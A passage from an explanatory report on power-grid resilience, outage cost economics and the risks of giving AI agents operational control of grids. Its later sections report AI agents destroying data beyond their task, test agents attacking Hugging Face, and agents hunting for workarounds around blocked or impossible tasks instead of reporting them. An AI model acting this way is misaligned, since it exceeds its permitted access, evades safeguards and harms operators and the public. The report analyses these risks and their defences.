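Evidence that skills are disappearing as older workers retire is weaker. Workers who ran sites before remote control became common are likely to be among the first to retire, but companies can train their successors, and few companies publish how many employees can still operate a site by hand. Sites may also need fewer staff, since the Polish farms had nobody on site and still generated electricity throughout the attack.

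Giving an agent operational control could make the problem worse, because human operators would get less practice if the agent did most of the routine switching. If the agent were disconnected after a mistake, the screens and controllers would still work, but too few people might have recent experience using them.

### Preparing to work without the network

Since 2025, several governments have asked infrastructure companies to prepare for long periods without their usual connections. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate advised them to be able to isolate vital control systems from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It also advised them to be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups and spare equipment stored where crews can reach it quickly.

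CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced a similar programme in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the programme calls for plans to operate in isolation "for weeks to months" and for practice in replacing systems or switching to manual operation. It also asks companies to assume that telephone, internet and outside suppliers may be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the law firm expects regulators and courts to consider it after an incident.

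In July 2026, the two agencies and their international partners published more detailed instructions on isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) refers to related programmes in Britain and Canada. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* recommends that US water companies test their isolation plans periodically and keep a paper copy. It is harder to find out how many utilities have tested their plans, or whether their crews have run sites by hand.

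Isolation and manual operation protect against different failures. An isolated control system can still open breakers and start pumps automatically, so it needs far fewer people than running 300 sites by hand. But isolation does not help if the fault is already inside, for example if an agent loaded the wrong settings into the controllers before anyone cut the connection. Isolation would also cut off an agent that runs in an outside data centre, so the company would have to manage without it until the isolation ended.

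## How the cost of an outage grows with its duration

Crews who work breakers by hand can end an outage weeks before anyone repairs the control system. How much money this saves depends on how long customers have already been without power, because the hourly cost of an outage changes as it continues.

Economists measure the cost with the value of lost load, the money lost for each unit of unserved energy. They usually give it in dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh) or per megawatt-hour, which is a thousand kWh. If c(t) is the value of lost load at time t after the power fails, the total cost is

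C = ∫ c(t) P_unserved(t) dt.

With a constant c, the cost would be proportional to the unserved energy. In practice c tends to fall, rise and fall again.

Some costs of an outage occur immediately and do not depend on how long it lasts. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, includes lost computer data, damaged machinery and ruined production batches among these. The hourly cost then falls because people can postpone shopping and paperwork, food is still cold and batteries still hold charge. It rises again as these reserves run out. Refrigerated goods may start to spoil after about four hours, and within days generators run out of fuel, shops run out of stock and unheated pipes freeze. If the outage continues, people buy generators or move away, and companies shift work elsewhere. The hourly cost may then drop as a result, but also because businesses that have closed permanently have no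 more sales to lose.

Suppose a town is missing a steady 10 MW, with these assumed rates:

| Period | Cost per kWh | Cost in this period | Total so far | Average per kWh so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | $40 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $40.00 |
| Rest of the first day | $5 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $6.46 |
| Days 2 to 7 | $12 | $17.3 million | $18.8 million | $11.21 |
| Days 8 to 30 | $6 | $33.1 million | $52.0 million | $7.22 |

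A week-long outage costs 12 times as much as a day-long one but lasts only seven times as long. A month-long outage lasts more than four times as long as a week-long one but costs less than three times as much. With a steady shortfall, cost rises faster than duration only while the current cost per day is above the average so far. A planner who multiplied the first day's cost by seven would underestimate the cost of the week by 42%.

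### Customer surveys

The best-known US survey figures come from the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, an online tool from Berkeley Lab, a government research centre. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes the latest update, which uses responses from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organisations.

The survey asks households how much they would pay for a backup service that kept their power on. Businesses add up their lost production and extra costs, such as restarting machines, then subtract savings such as unpaid wages and unused fuel, as Larsen, Eto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Release of Updated ICE Calculator*.

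| Length of outage | Cost per household | Household cost per kWh | Cost per business | Business cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $20.59 | $548 | $358 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5.03 | $3,571 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3.07 | $7,708 | $52 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2.18 | $13,878 | $31 |

A 24-hour outage lasts three times as long as an 8-hour one but costs a business only 1.8 times as much. If that pattern held for 94 days, roughly the average wait for power in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, the business would lose about $158,000. That is under $1,700 a day, or an eighth of its first-day loss, which seems implausibly low for a business without power for three months.

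The pattern is unlikely to continue in long outages because people behave differently in them. Most households told the surveyors they would temporarily move out if the power was off for more than 24 hours, and most businesses said they would shut down until it returned. The answers about shorter outages come from people who expect to stay at home or keep working. Those answers also leave out damage that starts only when a coping time runs out, such as burst pipes. The survey included a question about a three-day outage, but Berkeley Lab did not use the answers in the calculator.

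A long outage also tends to affect a larger area. Someone who loses power for an evening can eat at a restaurant across town, but not if the whole region is dark. ACIL Allen's *Value of Customer Reliability for Widespread and Long Duration Outages* therefore models such outages in Australia separately, adding social costs to the losses of households and businesses.

### Models of the whole economy

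A factory with power may still have to stop if its supplier has none. To include such effects, economists model how industries buy from one another, then remove electricity from some of them. In *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues did this for a utility's service area in Illinois, estimating how much outages of different lengths would reduce the area's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, over three months.

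| Length of outage | Lost GDP | Share of three months' GDP | Equivalent in normal days' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1.8 billion | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| 3 days | $3.7 billion | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 14 days | $15.2 billion | 10.4% | 9.5 |

The one-day outage costs more than a day's output, while the two-week outage costs less than ten days' output. Doubling the amount of backup power would cut the losses by only 11 to 14%, and it would help least in the longest outage.

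These results depend heavily on the input data, including the outage's duration. For the Texas outages of February 2021, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods for Natural Hazard‐Induced Power Outage* uses a duration of 14 days, while economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used 70.5 hours.

Some studies of longer outages assume a constant daily cost. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) estimates the benefit of a method of protecting transformers from geomagnetic storms by multiplying a daily loss of GDP by the time needed to replace a transformer, which it assumes is 180, 365 or 730 days. This probably overstates the benefit, because operators would reroute power and businesses would adapt long before two years passed.

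### What people stopped buying

On 25 February 2025, a transmission line fault cut power to more than 90% of Chile's population from mid-afternoon until around midnight. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026), in *Zero Energy Day*, compared that day's card payments with the same period in earlier years. Payments fell by about 35%, but half of the lost payments came back over the next four days. Car sales fell by 60% and recovered nearly all of the loss, while supermarket sales fell by 25% and recovered less than half.

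The blackout reduced sales by $70 million, or $36 million after accounting for the recovery in sales. With about 32 GWh of unserved energy, the loss was $1.12 to $2.17 per kWh. A Chilean government survey gave $6.43 per kWh for commercial outages of four hours or more, and dividing output by electricity use gave more than $14. Gonzales and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound because card payments don't capture lost factory production, discomfort or danger.

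Gonzales and colleagues found that comparing places with each other can understate the cost of long outages. If operators restore the most valuable districts first, the longest outages happen where each hour costs least. A simple comparison of Chilean districts suggested that losing one more percentage point of a day's electricity cut sales by only 0.1%. The estimate rose to 1.9% when the researchers used differences in outage length that came from the layout of the grid and the restart times of power plants. This estimate could still be biased, because operators may have chosen which plants to restart first.

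### Estimates for real outages

Estimates of the same blackout's cost can differ widely. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* puts Spain's loss from the Iberian blackout of April 2025 at under €400 million. It estimates from card payments and cash withdrawals that household spending fell by 34% that day, or 15% once a rebound is counted, and assumes that investment, exports and public spending did not change. The Spanish government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).

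Spain's main business lobby, CEOE, estimated that the power outage caused €1.6 billion in damage. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CEOE expected oil refineries to need a week or more to return to full operation, and that some industrial ovens had been damaged. These losses would not appear in card payment data. According to Ghana News Agency's *Business group says power outage in Spain caused €1.6bn in damages* (2025), some bank analysts expected a cost of €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion, though other experts thought companies could make up part of the lost production later in the year.

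The US Energy Department put American losses from the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion, according to *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022). At least one early estimate multiplied survey values by a rough figure for the energy lost, so an error in either would affect the result. If American customers lost about 39 GW for an average of 12 to 24 hours, the department's range works out to $4 to $21 per kWh not supplied.

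In Texas in February 2021, operators disconnected an average of 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or 987 GWh in total, according to EUCI's *Cost of winterizing Texas electricity grid worth the expense*. The Dallas economists valued this lost energy at $4.3 billion, Quartz's *Is winterizing the Texas electrical grid worth the cost* reports. If households and businesses each lost half of the energy, the ICE Calculator's 24-hour rates would put the cost at about $16 billion.

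Estimates of the total loss in Texas are much higher, ranging from $80 billion to $130 billion. They include losses from the storm as well as the outage, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. A pipe might have burst even with the power on, or only because the heating had stopped. The value of lost load measures what customers would have paid for electricity, and few would have expected a flooded house when they answered a survey.

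| Outage | Duration | Estimated cost | Method | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2025 | About 9 hours | $36 million to $70 million | Card payments | $1.12 to $2.17 |
| Spain, 2025 | About 16 hours | Under €400 million to €4.5 billion | Payments for the lowest, bank analysts' forecasts for the highest | €1.60 to €18 |
| US part of the 2003 blackout | Up to 4 days | $4 billion to $10 billion | Government range | About $4 to $21 |
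| Texas, 2021, electricity only | 70.5 hours | $4.3 billion | Value of lost load | $4.36 |
| Texas, 2021, with storm damage | 70.5 hours | $80 billion to $130 billion | Total losses | $81 to $132 |

The table can't show how cost grows with duration, because the methods for estimating cost differ more than the outages do. The estimates for Spain alone differ by a factor of 11.

### Puerto Rico after Maria

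The cost of Puerto Rico's blackout after Maria can be estimated only roughly. FEMA, the US disaster agency, values a day without electricity at $214 per person, however long the outage lasts. For 3.3 million people and an average of 94 days, this gives about $66 billion. Uncertainty in the average outage length alone gives a range of $45 billion to $88 billion. Even $66 billion looks too high, since it is about two-thirds of the island's annual economic output at the time, and the average customer was without power for only about a quarter of a year. Part of the reason is that FEMA bases its value on GDP per person in the whole United States, which is much higher than in Puerto Rico. These estimates do not include the cost of the deaths.

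Berkeley Lab has since surveyed Puerto Ricans about hypothetical outages, and their answers suggest that the daily cost changes as an outage continues. In *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions*, Baik, LaCommare and colleagues (2025) estimate that an island-wide outage would cost $1 billion if it lasted one day, $5 billion if it lasted 14 days and $29 billion if it lasted 30 days. The added cost averages about $0.3 billion a day from day 2 to day 14, then $1.5 billion a day until day 30. They calculate that FEMA's constant value is too high for outages of 2 to 26 days and too low for longer ones.

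The median answers rise less steeply than the totals. The median household would pay $15 to avoid a one-day outage, $200 for 14 days and $600 for 30 days. That is about $14 a day up to day 14 and $25 a day afterwards, an increase of three-quarters, compared with a fivefold increase for the totals. The median costs for businesses rise by similar proportions. Some of the steeper increase in the totals probably comes from the exponential curves that the researchers fitted to business costs, because exponential curves keep getting steeper. If the total kept growing as it did between days 14 and 30, a 94-day outage would cost about $33 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States.

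The outages in the survey also differed in area, not just duration. The one-day outage affected a neighbourhood, the 14-day outage a region and the 30-day outage the whole island, so people may have been reacting to the larger area. The sample was not representative and included few pharmaceutical companies. Baik and colleagues call their totals lower bounds because the totals leave out grid repairs, deaths and effects on companies that still have power. But the $29 billion total is nearly three times what the island's economy produces in a month, so it could also be too high.

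### Does cost rise faster than duration?

In the first day of an outage, cost rises more slowly than duration, as the US surveys show for both households and businesses. From one day to two weeks, the average cost per day falls by about 40% in the Illinois model and by almost two-thirds in the Puerto Rican totals. *Reliability as a Design Principle* (2026), a review of research on small local grids, says that outage costs may increase disproportionately with duration, but the evidence supports this only for part of the range.

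Between two weeks and a month, cost may rise faster than duration. The main evidence is the Puerto Rican survey, in which both the totals and the median answers suggest this pattern. There is little evidence for outages longer than a month. Costs could keep climbing as businesses fail, or level off as people leave and small generators become more common.

The cost at an individual site can rise much more steeply. An aluminium smelter may lose little in a two-hour outage but most of a year's production in a six-hour one. Averaging over a region smooths out such jumps because sites reach their limits at different times. In severe cold, though, thousands of buildings may freeze on the same night, and the regional cost could then jump too.

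### The "Business Blackout" scenario

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that leaves 93 million people without power in 15 US states and Washington, DC. It estimates the cost at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Malware takes control of 50 generators and forces them to overload and fail, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyberattack on US Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2015). Some areas get power back within a day, while others wait for weeks.

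The estimated cost depends most on how long the outage lasts. At FEMA's figure of $214 per person per day, a cost of $243 billion would require all 93 million people to be without power for 12 days, and $1 trillion would require 50 days. Since many of them get power back sooner, the others would have to wait longer or lose more per day to reach these totals.

Breaking 50 generators would not by itself keep the power off for that long. If each could produce 500 MW, the region would lose 25 GW, less than a fifth of what 93 million Americans use on average. Grids also have more generating capacity than average demand requires. In 2003, more than ten times as many generating units shut down, and most customers had power back within days because the machines still worked. With 50 generators broken, the restart would be slower and there might be rolling blackouts when demand is high, but most of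 the region's power plants could still run.

The attack would also have to succeed 50 times, even though relays normally disconnect an overloaded generator before it breaks. The report placed the scenario within the once-in-200-years probability that insurers should prepare for, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*. That probability rests on judgement rather than experience, because no publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a generator on a working grid.

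Severe scenarios like this one help insurers find out which claims could arrive together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) calls the attack improbable but technically possible, and estimates an insured loss of $71.1 billion. The scenario's $243 billion figure is more plausible for a blackout in severe cold. The Texas outage and storm together may have cost $80 billion or more, and Texas has less than a third as many people as the scenario's blackout affects.

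## What limits the harm from an AI agent's mistaken commands

In the Lloyd's scenario, attackers had to break into the controls of 50 generators to damage them. An AI agent does not need to break in if a utility has given it operational control, but as of 2026 few utilities have done so. Aguirre and Skinner's *AI In Grid Operations*, a summary from the research firm Verdantix, reports that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting and planning but still allow it little autonomous control in real time.

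### AI in control rooms in 2026

Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, is the clearest case of a company that lets AI act without approval. Its Optimizer Autopilot corrects mismatches between generation and demand by predicting how much more or less power the grid will need, then choosing and activating the cheapest offers from suppliers. Operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid put it into service between January and May 2025, according to Steiner's article on the company's own website, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The Autopilot's job is narrow, and conventional software has adjusted generators' output automatically for decades. Steiner does not describe the Autopilot opening breakers or changing relay settings.

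The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses several AI agents to review requests to take lines and power plants out of service, but the agents only advise the staff who make the decisions. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described the project as a pilot in July 2025, and CAISO now uses it every night. The agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the staff start work. Khuhro, an executive at the company that supplies the system, gives these figures in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* but doesn't say how often the agents miss a problem.

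AI can also help operators handle alarms. A control room can receive 1,000 an hour during a disturbance, Kroposki writes in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. His employer, the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, is developing a tool that sorts alarms, runs simulations and suggests actions for the operator to accept or refuse. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes three obstacles to wider use: utilities keep such systems off the cloud, confidentiality agreements prevent developers from getting the data they need for training, and the worst emergencies may be unlike anything in a model's training data.

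Other systems are still at the research stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a set of agents, tested on standard grid models, that run grid studies and explain the results. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) presents a language model trained to suggest which extra lines to open when a utility switches off part of its grid to prevent wildfires. Vendors advertise similar assistants. The one described in Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) runs a control room's analysis tools and briefs the operators.

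### How well agents do on grid tasks

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of failures on a simulated grid. The grid had 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run a full calculation for only 80 pairs and then had to name the 20 worst. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models tested, found 30% of the worst 20 on average. A simple rule of checking the pairs already carrying the most power found 52%, and choosing at random found 8%.

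The agents could also change generators' output to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models used this option. GPT-5.5's score varied widely across eight versions of the grid. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the results may already be out of date. The test also ignored voltage problems, which caused the Iberian blackout.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested decisions closer to those made in real operations. Three of Anthropic's Claude models had to decide whether solar plants on a simulated local network could raise their output without pushing the voltage more than 5% above normal. The models could simulate the result, read customers' meters and try part of the increase first. In some cases, the network's records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the three phases, a common clerical error.

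With these wrong records, a simple script that relied on the simulation broke the voltage limit on 13 of 23 unsafe requests. The smallest model, Haiku, did so on four, Sonnet on one and Opus on none. With written instructions on how to check a request, Haiku broke the limit on one, Sonnet on four and Opus on two, which is too few cases to show whether the instructions helped. The agents were also cautious, allowing only 68 to 76% of the increase when the records were right and the increase was safe.

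Xia then gave Haiku and Sonnet a checking tool that used separate meter readings. The models still broke the limit on 9 to 13 of 50 unsafe requests with wrong phase records, whether the tool was required or optional. The tool had approved nearly all of these requests because the meters carried the same wrong phase labels as the other records. BC Hydro's synchronism check failed for a similar reason.

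None of these violations would have wrecked a machine. Xia's unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to at most 6.5% above normal. Because Xia deliberately kept these requests close to the limit, the agents would probably make fewer errors on everyday requests.

### Destructive mistakes in software work

No AI agent is publicly known to have destroyed grid equipment. That is weak evidence of safety, because so few agents have had the chance. If serious errors happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

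exp(−λT),

which is still 5% when λT is 3. A system with a year and a half of service, like Swissgrid's, could therefore be prone to two serious errors a year and still have a clean record one time in twenty.

Agents have had much more freedom in ordinary software work, where they have destroyed data. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and wiped it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar (*48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). In October, an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edit, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised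 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for supervising agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Calculating how often agents cause such damage would also require a count of the tasks that went well.

Audits of recorded agent runs are more systematic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files or databases. It classed all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents violated the written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

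Some agents go far outside their task. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains why an agent's mistaken commands are worse than bad advice. A person can ignore a wrong answer, but a mistaken action has already changed something, and an early irreversible step limits every later correction.

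### Estimating the limit in five steps

How much of this could carry over to a grid depends on five things:

1. **Which equipment the agent can command.** An agent that only buys balancing power cannot close a generator's breaker. This limits equipment loss more firmly than it limits outages, because a cascade can spread to equipment the agent has no access to.
2. **Which harmful commands protection lets through.** Relays rarely stop an order to open a breaker, but a working synchronism check stops most out-of-phase closings.
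3. **How many assets share the same error.** One wrong order may affect one machine, while one wrong update may reach hundreds.
4. **What recovery requires.** The answer may be a command, a visit to each site or a new transformer.
5. **What each day costs.** This depends mainly on whether other equipment can take over.

Multiplying these together gives a rough expected harm:

H = N × s × q × T × d,

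where N is the number of assets the agent can command, s the share that receive the wrong command, q the chance that it damages or disables each of them, T the recovery time in days and d the daily cost per asset.

The expected loss from a bad command doesn't show how likely a severe loss is. Suppose ten generators receive a bad command, and each has a 1% chance of being damaged because its safeguard fails. The expected loss is a tenth of a generator. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of losing three or more generators is about 1 in 9,000. If they all depend on one setting and fail together when it is faulty, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 100.

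### Three mistakes at one utility

A utility might have a 400 MW power plant and 300 remotely controlled sites. Its AI agent could switch breakers, update the controllers that handle remote commands, and connect generators.

In the first mistake, the agent misreads a work plan and opens breakers that supply 2,000 MW. Staff restore the load evenly over eight hours, so the unserved energy is

½ × 2 GW × 8 h = 8 GWh.

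At $4 to $21 per kWh, the range for the US part of the 2003 blackout, losing these 8 million kWh would cost $32 million to $168 million. The loss would be larger if the outage set off a cascade, or if the customers included an aluminium smelter, whose pots can freeze in less than eight hours without power.

In the second, a faulty settings update disables remote control at all 300 sites. Nobody loses power at first, but as in the earlier example, ten crews need 30 days to repair all the sites. Suppose a site trips once a year on average, cutting off 10 MW, and that sending someone to reclose the breaker adds three hours to the outage. On average, half the sites are still waiting for repair during the month, so the extra loss is

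150 × (30/365) × 10 MW × 3 h ≈ 370 MWh,

or about 0.4 GWh. Everything depends on the weather. If a storm tripped 100 of the sites on the first night and the crews could reclose 60 a day, restoring them would take 40 hours and the loss would be ½ × 1 GW × 40 h = 20 GWh, two and a half times that of the first mistake.

In the third, the agent acts on a false reading, connects the 400 MW generator out of phase and destroys its step-up transformer. A new one takes 144 weeks, during which the plant could have produced up to

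0.4 GW × 144 weeks × 168 h per week ≈ 9,700 GWh.

Other plants would replace most of the lost power. If their power costs $20 more per MWh, the utility pays an extra $192,000 a day, or about $194 million over the wait for a replacement transformer, plus the transformer's price. The $20 is an assumption, but the result is plausible because a steam-turbine generator damaged by an out-of-phase closing in 2020 cost its owner about $163,000 a day, including repairs. A compatible spare that took eight weeks to install would cut the extra power cost to about $11 million.

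| | Wrong switching order | Faulty update | Destroyed transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment affected | Breakers supplying 2,000 MW | Controllers at 300 sites | One transformer |
| Why protection allows it | Opening a breaker is a normal command | The update looks valid | The synchronism check has failed |
| What ends it | Reclosing the breakers | A visit to every site | A replacement |
| Time to recover | 8 hours | 30 days | 144 weeks, or 8 with a spare |
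| Unserved energy | 8 GWh | 0.4 GWh, or about 20 with a storm | Possibly none |
| Rough cost | $32 million to $168 million | $1.5 million to $8 million without a storm | About $194 million, or $11 million with a spare |

The transformer costs the utility at least as much as the blackout, but its customers may never notice unless the region runs short of power. If shortages left them without the plant's full 400 MW for a total of twenty hours over almost three years, they would lose 8 GWh, the same amount as from the switching mistake.

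If the third mistake happens at several plants, both the daily cost and the recovery time grow with the number of machines broken. Suppose the region has 3,000 MW more generating capacity than it needs at peak demand. It could lose seven such plants (2,800 MW) without cutting anyone off, but losing ten would leave it 1,000 MW short at the peak. The owners would also compete for the same few spares, so recovery would take longer.

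### Do physics and protection keep accidental harm low?

There is a good case that existing safeguards limit the harm. Relays work without the control room, plant staff can see and hear what a distant agent cannot, and wrecking a machine usually takes several failures at once. If an agent wrongly orders one generator connection in 1,000, and the synchronism check independently fails one time in 100, one connection in 100,000 would go wrong. A company that makes 5,000 connections a year would have one faulty connection every 20 years on average, and many of those would occur at phase differences too small to do harm.

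These rates are invented, and the assumption of independence matters more than either of them. If a tenth of the agent's wrong orders came from a false signal that the check also relied on, the company would have a bad closing about every two years. Local staff are also a weaker barrier than they used to be, since many sites now have none.

These limits are weakest where the protection is itself software. An agent that can update relay settings could weaken the protection of many machines, with no effect until the next fault. Some barriers use no software, such as the ungated spillway that Taum Sauk lacked. A utility can prevent much of the relay problem by keeping relays out of the agent's operational control and having a person at the site approve any change. But that person still depends on the company's records. In a part of Xia's study that involved no agents, an automatic check based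 on simulation passed 42% of unsafe requests when a phase record was wrong. Separate meter readings and a small trial step cut this to 12%.

Many operators may also use the same model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to agents, warns that agents with similar training may act faster and in more correlated ways than the people they replace, though it describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. Two utilities with the same model still have different equipment, data and rules, so if the model misread a work plan at one, it would not normally repeat the mistake at the other. But a bad update from a shared supplier could reach both at once. Updating in stages is a simple defence. If the imagined utility had tried its update at ten sites first, ten crews could have repaired the damage in a day.

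An agent may also repeat its error or defend it. In the audit of agent runs, software agents failed to notice their mistakes through their own reasoning in 76% of cases. They still completed 72% of their tasks, because failed tests or error messages led them to correct course. Fewer tests are safe on a grid, since re-energising a damaged transformer may destroy it. People make this mistake too, and staff at the power plant in the US Southwest made it twice. Xia's agents read independent meters in 89 to 100% of cases without being told to. A relay that holds the breaker open until someone has inspected the equipment prevents the second attempt, whether a person or an agent is in charge.

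An agent could also interfere with repairs. If it is still connected while crews operate breakers by hand, it may treat the ones they have opened as a fault and close them, which could kill someone working on the line. Crews can block remote commands at the site, and the control room can disconnect the agent, but only once somebody suspects the agent, which may take a while. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

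The argument is convincing for a single machine with working, independent protection, but much less so for an error that reaches many machines through shared settings, records or suppliers.

### How a mistake differs from an attack

A mistaken command usually won't cause the worst case, which an attacker would deliberately seek. If 100 of the 55,000 US substations were critical, an error that disabled nine at random would have only about a 1.6% chance of hitting at least one of them. An agent's errors would not be spread so evenly, because a utility might well assign the agent to its busiest substations. Even so, an accident is unlikely to hit the critical substations on the hottest day of the year while relays are also disabled.

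On the other hand, an agent's mistaken commands come from a trusted source. They carry valid credentials, and staff who notice something odd may assume there is a reason for it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its test agents, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came in July.

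That incident also shows that an agent's errors need not be random. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), the agents' tasks were impossible as configured, and they looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem. A safeguard on a grid can also make a task impossible. An agent told to reconnect a power plant might find that a relay blocks the breaker from closing, and look for another way to close it. Even without intending damage, it would be drawn towards the weakest protection, as an attacker would. Treating the failures as independent and multiplying their small probabilities would therefore greatly underestimate the risk. Utilities could reduce that risk by having the agent stop and call a person whenever protection blocks a command, and by making sure the agent has no other route to the equipment.

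### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analysts based the forecast on their view that AI models are opaque and that small configuration changes can have unexpected effects. The announcement gives no probability and cites no past cases. Gartner also sells advice to the security managers it is warning.

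Gartner's example is a power grid on which a badly configured model mistakes demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. That would be the first of the three mistakes on a national scale, and the outage would probably be reversible, like Spain's. Grid operators would also have to give AI much more control than most have so far, unless Gartner counts a failure of conventional automation as AI.

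Gartner recommends tests on a full simulation of the system, monitoring that can roll back a change, and an override that only authorised operators can use. An override would help most if staff used it before the agent could repeat its command. Rolling back a change corrects a wrong setting if the sites still accept remote commands, but it cannot repair a damaged transformer.
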